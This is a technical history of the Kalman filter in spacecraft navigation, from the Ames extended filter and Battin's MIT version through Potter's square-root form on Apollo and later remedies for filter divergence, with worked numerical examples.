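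Suppose the filter estimates that a spacecraft is 44,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth, with a typical error of 30 kilometres. The navigator measures half the angle that the Earth's disc covers in the sky. The sine of this half-angle is the Earth's radius, 6,378 kilometres, divided by the distance, so the predicted reading is 8.33 degrees. Near that distance, each extra kilometre reduces the half-angle by 0.687 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree), so H is −0.687.

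If the instrument's typical error is 20 seconds of arc, the variance of the residual is

0.687² × 30² + 20² ≈ 825

and the gain is −0.687 × 900/825, or about −0.75 kilometres per second of arc. Suppose the half-angle turns out to be 40 seconds smaller than predicted. The estimated distance increases by 0.75 × 40 = 30 kilometres, to 44,030, and its typical error falls from 30 kilometres to about 21. At the next sighting, the computer will work out the slope again from the new estimate.

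Suppose an abort has put this spacecraft at its present distance instead of the planned 40,000 kilometres. A filter that used a linear approximation made at 40,000 kilometres would predict a half-angle about 300 seconds of arc too small, which is 15 times the instrument's typical error. The false residual would feed directly into the estimate. Computing the half-angle from the exact geometry avoids this error.

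This method is the *extended Kalman filter*, although McGee and Schmidt note that people often call it simply the Kalman filter. The proof of optimality does not hold for the extended filter, because its matrices are approximations that depend on the estimate. If the estimate is poor, the matrices will be poor too, and P will give a wrong figure for the error.

The spacecraft's computer would run the filter only after the crew had made a sighting. Smith and colleagues expected minutes or even hours between sightings, so the computer could be fairly slow and could stay off most of the time to save power.

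They also remarked on how directly they could use the theory. Its equations were the design, and an engineer could program them as they stood, whereas many optimisation theories only provide a standard for judging systems designed in some other way.

### The simulated flight

The group wrote its simulation in Fortran for the IBM 704, a room-sized computer. The program took up about 13,000 words of storage, some of it for features this study did not use. It needed about 15 minutes to simulate two and a half hours of flight.

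The reference path passed 4,766 kilometres above the Moon's surface and returned to within 72 kilometres of the Earth's surface. The simulated crew made 20 sightings, the first half an hour after the end of the launch burn and the rest at six-minute intervals. For each coordinate, the group assumed a typical launch error of 1 kilometre in position and 1 metre per second in velocity. Every run used the same randomly drawn set of launch errors, the one that led to the miss of 4,528 kilometres. The group tried instruments with typical errors of 5, 20, 50 and 200 seconds of arc.

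Before the first sighting, the best estimate was that the spacecraft was on its planned path, so the predicted miss was zero. As sightings came in, the predicted miss rose towards the true value, faster with accurate instruments than with poor ones. The filter gives a poor instrument a low gain, so it takes more readings to correct the initial estimate. With errors of 20 seconds of arc, the position was uncertain by about 4.8 kilometres after the last sighting.

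Taking sightings every three minutes instead of every six, for a total of 39 rather than 20 in the same two hours, cut the position error by roughly 20% and the velocity error by about 17%. If the error had depended only on averaging the readings, it would have fallen by 28%, since √(20/39) is 0.72. The reductions were smaller because the filter also used the launch statistics, which extra sightings don't improve.

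The estimate was also much more accurate in some directions than in others. The region of likely positions was a long ellipse pointing towards the Earth, because the distance to the Earth came mainly from its apparent size. For a spacecraft 44,000 kilometres away, an error of 20 seconds of arc in the Earth's direction shifts the calculated position sideways by about 4 kilometres. The same error in the half-angle, which is half the Earth's apparent width, shifts it towards or away from the Earth by about 29 kilometres. A designer could therefore improve the estimate by finding another way to measure the distance.

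In three further runs, the group deliberately violated one of the filter's assumptions by adding a constant error of 5 seconds of arc, which the filter's model did not include, to one angle at a time. The error made virtually no difference when added to either of the two direction angles, but adding it to the half-angle increased the errors in both position and velocity by about a third, even though it was only a quarter of the size of the random error. Random errors tend to cancel over 20 sightings, but a constant error does not. Smith and colleagues warned designers to look carefully at errors of this kind.

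Apart from those three runs, the simulation matched the filter's assumptions. The simulated spacecraft obeyed the same law of gravity as the filter's model, and the group drew the random errors from the distributions that the filter assumed. The results therefore showed that a computer could carry out the method and that it would work if the specification was right, but not how well it would handle forces left out of the equations. Smith and colleagues listed the remaining work, which included designing a suitable computer and instruments, studying the real errors more closely, and integrating the filter into a complete guidance system.

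### How much better was it than the alternatives?

Smith and colleagues compared the filter with three other methods. Two of them did badly.

The simplest method needs only two sightings. Each set of three angles gives a position, and the two positions and the time between them give the velocity. With errors of 20 seconds of arc in the angles, the estimates were about five times less accurate than the filter's. They were almost as uncertain as the flight plan itself, so the crew would have learned little from them. But the calculation was easy enough to do without a digital computer, and the group suggested keeping the method as a backup in case the computer failed.

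A second method smooths each angle separately by fitting a curve to a long run of readings, and then computes a position from the smoothed angles. If a straight line fits well enough, the smoothed value at the end of k evenly spaced readings has a typical error of about 2/√k times that of a single reading. Near the end of the sightings, each second of arc of error in the angles meant about 1.5 kilometres of error in position. To match the filter's 4.8 kilometres, the smoothed angles had to be good to 3.2 seconds of arc. Starting from errors of 20 seconds, that takes

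k = (2 × 20/3.2)² ≈ 156

readings, compared with the filter's 20. With errors of 200 seconds of arc, it takes about 1,300. The smoothing method needs so many largely because it makes no use of what engineers know about the accuracy of the launch.

The third method, which JPL used on the ground, processes all the sightings in one batch and chooses the most probable path given those sightings and the launch statistics. Its formulas looked nothing like Kalman's, but Smith and colleagues suspected that the two methods must agree, because the same question can't have two different best answers. They rewrote the batch formulas to update the estimate after each sighting and, for sightings with unrelated errors, obtained the filter's equations exactly. In practice the two methods would differ slightly because they apply the straight-line approximation at different points.

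So the filter was no more accurate than the best existing method, but it took less computation to update the answer after each sighting. The batch method needs one large calculation to produce a single answer at the end of a tracking run. A crew that wants a new answer after every sighting would have to repeat that calculation each time, inverting a six-by-six matrix. The filter inverts a three-by-three matrix, and if the errors in the three angles are unrelated, it can process the angles one at a time and replace the inversion with a simple division. The difference is greater still when errors persist from one sighting to the next, because the batch method then has to invert a matrix that grows with every sighting.

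Computing mattered more aboard a spacecraft than on the ground, where the batch method already worked, but the new method soon became known there too. Anderson (1963), at JPL, described the formulas then in use for determining the orbits of space vehicles and included a section on "Schmidt-Kalman Estimation" as well as the usual least squares.

### Battin's version at MIT

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon. Three months later, NASA awarded the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory the first major contract of the lunar programme, to design the navigation and guidance system for all the Apollo spacecraft (MIT Technology Review, *Apollo's Rocket Scientists*, 2009). The laboratory's engineers had been studying midcourse guidance for about two years, starting with a plan for an unmanned craft to photograph Mars.

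One of them, Richard Battin, had his own version of the filter by September 1961. It is hard to say how much of it was independent. The National Academy of Engineering's *Memorial Tributes* (2016) credits Battin with devising the filter before he read about Kalman's work. Battin himself claimed less in *A Statistical Optimizing Navigation Procedure for Space Flight* (1961), where he attributed the step-by-step form of the estimator to Kalman, thanked Schmidt for pointing out Kalman's "excellent work", and credited Schmidt's group with the first application to space navigation. He did claim to have worked without detailed knowledge of what Schmidt was doing, and to have found a much simpler derivation as a result.

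Both can be true if Battin had finished the derivation before he heard of Kalman, but the text, which he revised in May 1962, does not give the order of events. It does show that the two groups were in contact. Battin also thanked Gerald Smith of Ames for correcting a basic mistake in the treatment of measurement errors that persist from one sighting to the next.

Battin's derivation uses only least squares. Like Hampton's later one, it finds the weight on the residual that minimizes the sum of the variances. Because the crew measures one angle at a time, the variance of the residual is a single number, *a*, and there is no matrix to invert. Battin also showed that if the weight is off by *y*, the expected squared error rises by *a* times the sum of the squares of *y*'s components. In the earlier example with readings of 100 and 103 metres, *a* was 5 and the best weight was 0.8, which left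 a variance of 0.8. A weight of 0.5 is off by 0.3, so the variance rises by 5 × 0.3² = 0.45, to 1.25.

An engineer who knew least squares could follow this in a few pages, without the geometry of random variables that Kalman had used. But Battin worked only with small deviations from a reference path, whereas the Ames group computed the matrices around the current estimate.

### Choosing the next star

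The Ames group had fixed its sightings in advance. Battin wanted to know which ones were worth making.

The instrument in Battin's study measures the angle between a star and the edge of the Earth or the Moon. Each angle gives information about position in a single direction, roughly at right angles to the line of sight to the Earth or Moon. If the Moon is 100,000 miles away, moving 10 miles sideways changes the angle by 0.1 milliradians, twice the instrument's typical error of 0.05 (about 10 seconds of arc). Moving straight towards the Moon hardly changes the angle. A crew therefore needs sightings in several directions. Battin proved that a perfect instrument reduces the position uncertainty most by measuring along the longest axis of the error ellipsoid, where the position is most uncertain. Stars and planets seldom lie in exactly the right places for this, so the practical method was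 to try every available pair.

At each of a series of decision points, the computer would follow these rules:

1. Estimate the velocity correction needed to reach the target, and how uncertain that correction is. If the uncertainty is a small enough fraction of the correction, fire the engine.
2. Otherwise, calculate how much each possible sighting would reduce the uncertainty in the position on arrival. If the best one would reduce it by enough, make that sighting.
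3. Otherwise, do nothing until the next decision point.

The first rule keeps the crew from wasting fuel on a correction that is mostly error, and the second keeps them from making sightings that add little information. Both rely on calculating the filter's accuracy in advance, which also let Battin test the rules without simulating many random flights.

In the test, the computer chose among 40 combinations, pairing each of the 20 brightest stars with either the Earth or the Moon. It rejected any in which the star was more than 70 degrees from the horizon, or in which either line of sight came within 15 degrees of the Sun. It also required a sunlit horizon and at least 15 minutes between sightings. The rule for engine burns worked well except for the last burn before the Moon. The timing of that burn is critical because the correction needed grows quickly as the spacecraft nears its target,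 and Battin ended up setting the times of all the burns in advance.

One flight to the Moon took 40 sightings over 62.5 hours. After the first sighting, the position on arrival was uncertain by about 2,500 miles, and after the second by about 1,500. Eleven sightings reduced the uncertainty to 719 miles before the first engine burn, at five hours. By the end, the crew would have known the spacecraft's position to within 1.2 miles.

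Raising the threshold for a worthwhile sighting reduced the number of sightings the crew had to make. Battin's results for the outward flight follow, with engine burns at the same four times in each case.

| Sightings | Uncertainty in final position (miles) | Typical distance from planned point (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.70 | 3.9 |
| 77 | 1.10 | 7.1 |
| 55 | 1.10 | 8.7 |
| 40 | 1.20 | 11.0 |
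| 32 | 0.84 | 17.4 |

The last two columns differ because sightings after the final burn improve the estimate of position, but the crew has no further burn with which to correct the course. The flight with 32 sightings ended with a better estimate than the flight with 40 because it happened to include three sightings after the last burn, while the other had only two.

In another pair of runs, Battin put the final uncertainty at about two miles and the distance from the planned point at about twelve. The crew could correct the miss with an extra burn six minutes before arrival, but shifting the path that far in so little time would take a velocity change of 68 miles per hour in one run and 104 in the other, compared with 78 for all the planned burns of the 40-sighting flight combined.

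The two-mile figure also depended on conditions outside the filter. Battin varied the Sun's direction to simulate flights at different times of year, which changed which parts of the Earth and Moon were lit and so which sightings the crew could make. With about 40 sightings each time, the final uncertainty ranged from 1.2 to 6.5 miles. The sharpness of the Moon's edge mattered about as much. Battin had assumed that the crew could locate the edge to within half a mile, which gave a final uncertainty of 1.1 miles with 77 sightings. When the edge was uncertain by five miles, the final uncertainty rose to 5.4 miles with the same filter and almost the same number of sightings.

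## What flew on Apollo

The Ames group had simulated its filter on a computer that filled a room. The computer that flew to the Moon took up one cubic foot, weighed 70 pounds and ran on 70 watts, according to *Apollo Navigation, Guidance, and Control Systems* (Hoag, 1969), a progress report from the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory. Each landing mission needed two, one in the command module, which took the crew to lunar orbit and back to Earth, and one in the lunar module, which landed.

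*Application of Kalman Filtering Techniques to the Apollo Program* (Battin and Levine, 1970) describes the filters that ran on these computers. It is a chapter of *Theory and Applications of Kalman Filtering*, a textbook from AGARD, a NATO advisory group. Each computer had about 37,000 words of permanent memory, but only 2,048 words that a program could change in flight. A word held a sign and 14 binary digits, or a little over four decimal digits. Most of the navigation programs joined two words to get about eight decimal digits.

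### How rounding can switch off the filter

Suppose a computer keeps only four significant digits. It has an estimate of a distance with a variance of 10,000, so the typical error is 100 metres. An instrument with a variance of 0.1 then takes a reading. The variance of the residual is 10,000.1, which the computer rounds to 10,000. It therefore calculates a gain of 10,000/10,000 = 1 and a variance for the new estimate of (1 − 1) × 10,000 = 0.

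The new estimate is fine, because the correct gain is 0.99999, but the variance should be 0.1, not 0. At the next reading the gain will be 0/(0 + 0.1) = 0, and without process noise to raise the variance again, every later gain will be 0 too. Further readings will then have no effect on the estimate, however wrong it becomes.

With several state variables, rounding can also produce negative variances. Suppose two errors each have a variance of 1 and are nearly identical, so their covariance is just below 1. If accumulated rounding pushes it up to 1.001, the computed variance of the difference between the two errors is

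1 + 1 − (2 × 1.001) = −0.002

which is impossible. If an instrument now measures that difference with a variance of 0.003, the computed variance of the residual is 0.001 and the gains come out as −1 and 1. Their signs are the wrong way round, so the filter will move both estimates away from the truth.

Eight digits make these failures rarer but don't rule them out. Battin and Levine warned that a covariance matrix could stop being valid after many computations.

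### Potter's square root

*A Square-Root Kalman Filter Using Only QR Decompositions* (2022) credits the remedy to James Potter, the MIT engineer who had compared criteria for estimators with Robert Stern. Instead of the covariance matrix P, the computer stores a matrix W for which

P = WWᵀ

For a single quantity, W is the typical error, so a variance of 10,000 becomes a W of 100. With several quantities, the variance of any linear combination of the errors is a sum of squares of numbers computed from W, so rounding can make it inaccurate but not negative.

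W also needs fewer digits than P, because its entries cover a smaller range. The Apollo computer used fixed-point arithmetic, in which the programmer fixes each number's maximum size in advance, which sets the smallest step between numbers. Suppose the typical error in position may be as large as 1,000 kilometres. With 28 binary digits, the smallest nonzero variance the computer can store corresponds to a typical error of about 61 metres. If the computer stores the typical error itself, the smallest step is about 4 millimetres.

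Between measurements, W needs only one multiplication:

W′ = ΦW

Each column of W follows the same equation as a small deviation in the state, so the computer can use that equation to carry the columns forward one at a time. Battin and Levine considered this the method's main computational advantage.

The programs processed measurements one number at a time, so H was a single row and R a single number. The correction is

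z = WᵀHᵀ

a = zᵀz + R

K = Wz/a

W_new = W − γKzᵀ, with γ = 1/(1 + √(R/a))

Here *a* is the variance of the residual and K is the usual gain. The factor γ ensures that the new W, multiplied by its transpose, gives the same covariance matrix as Kalman's formula.

In the earlier example of an object moving along a line, W starts as the identity matrix. One second later its rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1). A position reading with a variance of 1 gives z = (1, 1), *a* = 3 and gains of 2/3 and 1/3, as before. Then γ is 0.634, and the rows of the new W are (0.577, 0.577) and (−0.211, 0.789). Multiplying this W by its transpose gives variances of 2/3 and a covariance of 1/3, the same values the ordinary filter gives.

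On the same problem, with W = 100 and R = 0.1, the four-digit computer still rounds *a* to 10,000 and the gain to 1. But √(R/a) is 0.003162, so γ rounds to 0.9970, and the new W is 100 − 99.70 = 0.30. The computed variance is 0.09 instead of 0.1, and the next gain will be 0.47 instead of 0.5. Both figures are slightly low, but the filter keeps using its readings.

*A Square-Root Kalman Filter Using Only QR Decompositions* goes further and states that the Apollo computer, with its 15-bit arithmetic, could not run the ordinary filter. That claim overlooks the computer's use of double words for greater precision. Battin and Levine argued more modestly that W kept the covariance matrix valid and saved computation and scarce memory.

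A Kalman filter normally accounts for process noise by adding Q to the covariance matrix. There is no equally simple way to update the matrix's square root, W, so the MIT engineers left process noise out. Without it, new readings eventually count for almost nothing, as in a long running average, even if the arithmetic is perfect. To prevent this, the programs reset W to larger values from time to time.

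### The navigation programs

The filter estimated different quantities in different phases of the flight.

| Phase | Computer | Measurements | State variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the Earth and the Moon | Command module | Angle between a star and a landmark or horizon | 6: position and velocity |
| In orbit | Command module | Direction of a landmark | 9: position and velocity, and the landmark's position |
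| Rendezvous | Command module | Direction of the lunar module, and its distance by radio | 6: position and velocity of one craft, normally the lunar module |
| Rendezvous | Lunar module | Distance of the command module, its rate of change, and two radar antenna angles | 8: position and velocity of one craft, and two constant errors in the antenna angles |

On the way to the Moon, the navigator chose a star and a landmark or horizon, and the computer could point the sextant at them. The sextant magnified 28 times and had two lines of sight. The navigator brought the two images together and pressed a button, and the computer recorded the angle and the time. Before updating its estimate of the spacecraft's position and velocity, the computer displayed how much the reading would change it. The navigator could reject the reading if he distrusted the change or the sighting.

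In orbit, the navigator could track a landmark even if nobody knew its exact position. The computer made a rough estimate of the landmark's position from the first sighting, then used later sightings to refine it together with the spacecraft's position and velocity. A crew could use this to locate a possible landing site. Position and velocity for the spacecraft and position for the landmark make nine state variables, so the matrix W has 81 entries, which at two words each would take 162 of the computer's 2,048 words of erasable memory.

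A direction consists of two numbers, but the correction can use only one at a time. The programs therefore converted each direction into two angles, measured from two imaginary stars, and ran the correction once for each angle.

The lunar module's radar was mounted apart from the gyroscope platform used as the reference for directions, so their alignment was uncertain. The program treated the misalignment as two constant errors and estimated them along with the other six variables, as Smith and colleagues had suggested for errors of this kind. Because the software worked with three-component vectors, it also carried a ninth variable that was always zero.

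### Apollo 8 and the Earth's blurred edge

In December 1968, Apollo 8 tested the midcourse program on a flight to the Moon for the first time. Jim Lovell, the navigator, was to measure angles between stars and the sunlit horizons of the Earth and Moon, which was simpler than finding landmarks.

The Earth's horizon was a poor target because the atmosphere blurs it, as Donn Eisele had confirmed from orbit on Apollo 7. A filter in the sextant, meant to sharpen the contrast between land and water, also removed blue light, which made the upper part of the horizon harder to see. Prototypes of the sextant had a blue-sensitive light meter for detecting the horizon, but the production version left it out because ground tracking would be the main source of navigation between the Earth and the Moon.

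The engineers decided to calibrate Lovell instead. A person with a little practice tends to pick the same height in the haze each time, and the computer can allow for a known height. In a few hours on a simulator at MIT, Lovell consistently chose a level 32.8 kilometres above the sea-level horizon, and the engineers put that figure into the computer. They were not sure the simulator was realistic, so they checked the figure in flight against ground tracking. Lovell's first eleven sightings implied a height of 18.2 kilometres, and the computer received the new value, though a later estimate was nearer 23 kilometres.

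From 30,000 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres), the 14.6-kilometre difference between the first two figures spans about 54 seconds of arc. The sextant measured angles in steps of 10 seconds. From 140,000 nautical miles, the same difference spans less than 12 seconds, so the exact height mattered much less.

After a course correction, the computer received a new position and velocity from the ground. Hoag reports how the predicted closest approach to the Moon then changed as Lovell took more sightings.

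| Sightings since the ground's figures | Predicted height above the Moon (nautical miles) |
|---|---|
| None | 69.7 |
| 31 of the Earth's horizon | −32 |
| 9 more of the Earth's horizon, after recalibrating the sextant | 92.9 |
| 16 of the Moon's horizon, from about 45,000 nautical miles | 67.1 |
| 15 more, from about 30,000 nautical miles | 67.5 |

Engineers later put the true figure at about 68.8 nautical miles, so the last onboard estimate was off by 1.3. But after the first 31 sightings, the computer had predicted that the spacecraft would hit the Moon.

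Hoag did not find this surprising, since the spacecraft was far from both the Earth and the Moon at the time. But a filter with correct covariances does not, on average, make a good estimate worse. An error of 100 nautical miles suggests that the filter's uncertainties were wrong, either too large for the ground's figures or too small for the sightings. The sextant also turned out to have a constant error that the filter did not model, and correcting it took an adjustment of one 10-second step.

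A few sightings of the Moon's horizon, which was sharper and nearer, corrected the estimate. By then the on-board and ground figures agreed so closely that mission staff considered using the on-board ones for the burn into lunar orbit. They used the ground figures because the flight plan called for them and nobody had a strong reason to change it.

On the way home Lovell made 138 more sightings. Engineers later ran these sightings through a simulation to find out how the crew would have managed without help from the ground. The simulation started from the computer's own estimate as the spacecraft came out from behind the Moon. The simulated estimate put the angle of entry into the atmosphere at 6.38 degrees below the horizontal. Ground tracking gave 6.48, and any angle within half a degree of 6.5 was safe.

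The estimate of vertical speed at entry was less accurate. It differed from the ground's figure by 236 feet per second, outside the conservative tolerance of 200. But Lovell had stopped taking sightings 16 hours before entry, and a crew without ground support would have continued. When the engineers simulated the remaining planned sightings with realistic errors, the typical error in vertical speed fell to about 41 feet per second, plus a constant error of about 27. Hoag concluded that the system had clearly demonstrated it could bring a crew home. That conclusion rests partly on simulated sightings, because the real ones left the vertical speed outside the tolerance.

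### The ground did most of the navigating

*Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), opens with a 2002 remark by Peter Kachmar, who called on-board Kalman filtering "an important factor" in the success of the lunar landings. His claim is reasonable, but the filter did not steer Apollo to the Moon. Battin and Levine state that ground tracking was the primary system on Apollo 8, while the on-board system had to confirm that the path was safe and get the crew home if contact with the ground failed.

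The word "prime" adds to the confusion. NASA's slide set *Apollo Onboard Navigation Techniques* lists the main computer's navigation during coasting flight as prime, but the slides compare methods aboard the spacecraft. The backup they list is a separate guidance system in the lunar module.

When Apollo 8 left lunar orbit, the crew depended on the on-board computer for steering, but not on the filter's estimate of position and velocity. The burn took place behind the Moon, where, as MIT Technology Review notes, crews had no radio contact during some of the most critical manoeuvres. Calculating the required change in velocity depends on knowing the spacecraft's position and velocity, but the ground had supplied that target beforehand. During the burn, the on-board system used gyroscopes and accelerometers to hold the spacecraft's direction and stop the engine at the right moment.

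Hoag describes a tracking network that sent its data to a computer complex in Houston, but does not name the estimation method used there. It could have been batch least squares or the Schmidt–Kalman method, since JPL's 1963 formulas included both. Without knowing which was used, we can't treat the accuracy of Apollo's ground tracking as evidence that the Kalman filter worked, so that evidence has to come from the spacecraft.

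### Rendezvous

The strongest evidence comes from rendezvous. After a landing, the lunar module had to find the command module in orbit around the Moon, and the two craft were out of contact with the Earth for part of every two-hour orbit. Rendezvous depended on the position of one craft relative to the other. The lunar module's radar could measure this directly, whereas a ground station had to track both craft and compare the results.

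Crews practised in Earth orbit first. In October 1968, two months before Apollo 8, the Apollo 7 crew approached the spent upper stage of their rocket. The computer calculated an interception burn using only the directions Eisele measured through the sextant, and its solution agreed with the ground's to within a fraction of a foot per second. The crew used the on-board solution for the burn of 18 feet per second, and then needed only one further correction, of about 2 feet per second.

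The risk was greater on Apollo 9, in March 1969. James McDivitt and Russell Schweickart flew the lunar module away from the command module and had to get back to it because the lunar module could not return to Earth. The lunar module, the command module and the ground each calculated the final interception burn independently.

| Source | Forward (feet per second) | Upward (feet per second) | Time since launch |
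|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar module, by radar | 19.4 | 9.7 | 97 h 57 min 59 s |
| Command module, by sextant | 19.5 | 9.0 | 97 h 58 min 9 s |
| Ground tracking | 19.6 | 10.5 | 97 h 57 min 45 s |

McDivitt and Schweickart used the lunar module's own solution. During the 20-minute coast that followed, they made two small corrections, both calculated on board, and then braked by hand.

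## Where the filter's assumptions failed and how engineers repaired it

The Apollo programs reset the matrix W from time to time so that new readings would keep affecting the filter's estimates. Engineers tracking satellites with the filter had the same problem in the 1960s and called it *divergence*. A filter diverges when its actual error grows while the error it calculates stays small.

### How a filter diverges

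Suppose a target moves one unit per second along a line, and an instrument measures its position every second with an error variance of 1. In the filter's model, the target is stationary and there is no process noise. The filter therefore averages all the readings, as it did with the steady voltage. If we ignore the measurement noise to isolate the effect of the wrong model, the readings are 1, 2, 3 and so on.

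After 100 readings the average is 50.5, but the target is at 100. The estimate is wrong by 49.5 units, while the filter computes a variance of 1/100, or a typical error of 0.1. The gain has shrunk so far that each new reading moves the estimate by only half a unit while the target moves one unit, so the error keeps growing by half a unit every second.

Jazwinski, Schmidt and colleagues (1968), in *Suboptimal Filtering*, used this case to explain what was going wrong in orbit estimation. Stanley Schmidt, then at a NASA contractor, wrote that part of the study in 1967. He cited several earlier accounts of the problem, including an article by Schlee, Standish and Toda published that June. In a real orbit, the model leaves out motion caused by forces such as air drag and leaking gas. Schmidt noted that these errors accumulate, whereas an instrument's errors have a limit and usually matter less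 as more stations contribute readings.

Better instruments can make divergence worse. Jazwinski and Bailie (1967), in *Adaptive Filtering*, explained that very precise observations quickly reduce the filter's reported uncertainty, until the forces left out of its model matter more than the errors the filter allows for.

Batch least squares has the same weakness, since it also fits one path to all the data. Schmidt was puzzled that so little had been published about it, although engineers had used batch methods for much longer than the filter. He suggested that analysts had been throwing out old batches by hand whenever the fit became poor.

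### Adding process noise

The commonest repair is to add process noise, even when nobody believes that random pushes are the real problem. Before each new reading, the computer adds a variance q to P, which stops the gain from shrinking to zero. Hagar (1973), in *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering*, derived the gain at which the filter settles. With a measurement variance of 1, it is the positive solution of

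K² + qK − q = 0

If the estimate is L units behind the target after one correction, it is L + 1 behind just before the next. That correction removes a fraction K of the gap, so a steady lag satisfies L = (1 − K)(L + 1), which gives L = (1 − K)/K. Measurement noise adds random scatter with variance K/(2 − K). The results for the moving target are as follows.

| Added variance q | Gain | Lag behind the target | Typical scatter from noise | Typical error reported |
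|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (after 100 readings) | 0.01 | 49.5 and growing | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Adding process noise makes the estimates scatter more. If the target really were standing still, the typical error of the filter with q = 1 would never fall below 0.67, however many readings it took. Without process noise, the error would fall to 0.1 after 100 readings and keep shrinking.

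The theory of process noise is sound when the disturbances are independent random pushes of known variance. Here the target moves steadily, so q compensates for an error in the model instead. Schmidt called such terms "pseudo-errors". Hagar wrote that a designer who doesn't know the true motion has to guess Q, and showed that this repair only delays divergence if the model's error keeps growing. In the table, the lag is proportional to the target's speed, so if the target kept accelerating, all of these filters would fall further and further behind.

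Some theory does support a cautious guess. Hagar cites Andrew Jazwinski's theorem that if the filter's starting covariance, Q and R are all at least as large as the true ones, the real error covariance is no larger than the one the filter computes. But the theorem assumes the law of motion is correct. Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, also allowed for errors in the law of motion and found conditions under which the real error stays bounded. The bound can still be far too large for a mission, so the designer has to choose Q by some other means.

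Jazwinski and Bailie proposed letting the residuals choose it. They called the size of the residuals the only enduring link between the analysis and the real world. For a single directly measured quantity, their simplest rule is

q = (residual)² − (P + R), or zero if that is negative

where P is the variance after the last correction. P + R is the squared residual to expect if the model is right, so the rule adds noise only when the residual is surprisingly large. With the moving target and no measurement noise, it adds nothing for the second reading. At the third, the residual is 1.5 and its square is 2.25, against an expected 1.5, so q is 0.75. As readings continue, q settles at 1 and the lag at 0.62, as in the third row of the table. Nobody had to guess.

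A single residual is weak evidence, though, and one wild reading can make q far too large. Jazwinski and Bailie thought that later readings would correct the error, and suggested an upper limit on q. Their method also makes the gains depend on the readings, so an engineer can no longer calculate the filter's accuracy before the flight. They conceded that only numerical experiments could show how well the method worked.

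Schmidt suggested raising the gain directly. For a single quantity, he replaced the usual gain with (P′ + cR)/(P′ + R), where c ranges from 0, which gives the ordinary filter, to 1, which makes the estimate equal the latest reading. With c = ½, the estimate's lag behind the moving target settles at half a unit. Schmidt hoped to choose such settings from the accuracy a mission needed, which would remove some of the "black magic" in going from theory to practice, though experiments would still have to supply the values.

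Engineers have still not settled how to set Q. *Covariance Realism*, a paper on orbit estimation, describes trial and error as the traditional method and warns that it can fail. It uses an alternative that calculates Q from the uncertainty in the force model. *Applying Correlation Methods to Relative Navigation* (Mamich and Zanetti, 2024) develops a filter that adapts to unmodelled forces, in this case the difference between two gravity models.

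### Errors that repeat

An engineer who knows what the model is missing can add it to the state, which works better than adding noise. For the moving target, the missing quantity is velocity. With velocity in the state, the filter fits a straight line to the readings instead of a constant. After 100 readings its typical error is about 0.2, with no lag.

The same idea handles instruments that have a constant error, or *bias*. The lunar module's program had used it for the radar antenna, and Zanetti and Bishop (2017), in *Kalman Filters with Uncompensated Biases*, call it the standard technique for such errors. This repair stays within Kalman's theory as long as the bias behaves as modeled.

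Carpenter and D'Souza reproduce NASA advice on choosing that model. If the filter treats the bias as a constant, its variance keeps shrinking and the estimate becomes outdated when the bias changes. If the filter treats it as a *random walk*, which adds a random step each time, the variance grows without limit during a long gap between measurements and can exceed the largest number the computer can represent. NASA prefers a *Gauss–Markov* model, in which the bias decays towards zero while random steps keep disturbing it. For example, if each new bias is 0.9 times the old one plus a random step of variance 0.19, the variance settles at 1, because 0.9² × 1 + 0.19 = 1.

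Every added quantity makes the matrices larger, and some quantities are hard to estimate from the available readings. In 1963 Schmidt described a way to allow for an uncertain quantity without estimating it. The filter keeps the quantity's variance and its covariance with the rest of the state, but sets the gain for that quantity to zero. Engineers now call such quantities *consider states*.

Suppose a stationary object's position has a variance of 4. The instrument has a constant error with a variance of 1, and each reading adds a fresh random error, also with a variance of 1. At the first reading the variance of the residual is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The position gain is 4/6, and the position's variance falls to 4/3. The position error is now correlated with the constant error, with a covariance of −2/3 if we define each error as the true value minus the estimate. At the second reading the variance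 of the residual is

4/3 + 2 × (−2/3) + 1 + 1 = 2

and the position gain is (4/3 − 2/3)/2 = 1/3. The position's variance falls to 1.11, which is also the real expected squared error.

A filter that ignored the constant error would calculate a variance of 0.44 after the same two readings, when the actual variance was 1.23. Estimating the constant error along with the position would give 1.09. In this case, Schmidt's method loses very little accuracy and calculates its error correctly. The method is properly derived, but the designer must know the variance of the quantity left unestimated.

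### Readings that are too good, and readings that are wrong

The extended filter can also err when it combines a precise measurement with a poor estimate. Suppose a spacecraft's filter puts a space station 1,000 metres straight ahead, with a typical error of 100 metres both along the line of sight and sideways. A radar then measures the distance to within 1 metre. The filter uses a straight-line approximation, in which a small sideways shift doesn't change the distance. But if the station is 1,000 metres ahead and 100 metres to one side, the distance is 5 metres longer. The gain along the line of sight is 10,000/10,001, so the filter treats almost all of those 5 metres as distance ahead. Its estimate of the distance ahead is then about 5 metres too long, but it reports a typical error of 1 metre.

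*Underweighting* reduces the gain while the estimate is poor. When calculating the residual's variance, the computer multiplies the part due to the state's uncertainty by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.2, the gain becomes 10,000/12,001, or 0.83. The covariance formula that is valid for any gain then gives a typical error of about 17 metres. The estimate is temporarily less precise, but its reported error is now large enough to account for the real one, and later readings still have enough weight to correct it.

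The Space Shuttle's navigation used underweighting, which makes the filter correct its estimate less in response to a measurement. Engineers choose the underweighting factor by judgment. The second-order filter is more principled because it calculates the extra variance caused by curvature in the measurement function, but engineers long avoided it because it took too much computing. Carpenter and D'Souza list both methods as effective, along with the use of consider states. They report that exaggerating the measurement noise R works less well, though it looks like the obvious shortcut.

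Some readings are wrong, and engineers reject them with a test they call *editing*. The filter already computes the variance of the residual, so the computer can discard any reading whose residual is more than, say, three standard deviations from zero. If the errors are Gaussian, this test discards about one good reading in 370. It has a statistical basis as long as P is right.

When P is wrong, editing can make divergence permanent. In the earlier example of a moving target modeled as stationary, the average after six readings is 3.5. The seventh reading is 7, so its residual is 3.5. This exceeds the limit of three times √(1 + 1/6), or 3.24, and the filter rejects the reading. The estimate then stays at 3.5 while the target moves away, so the filter rejects every later reading too. After 100 seconds the error is 96.5 units, almost twice what it would have been without editing.

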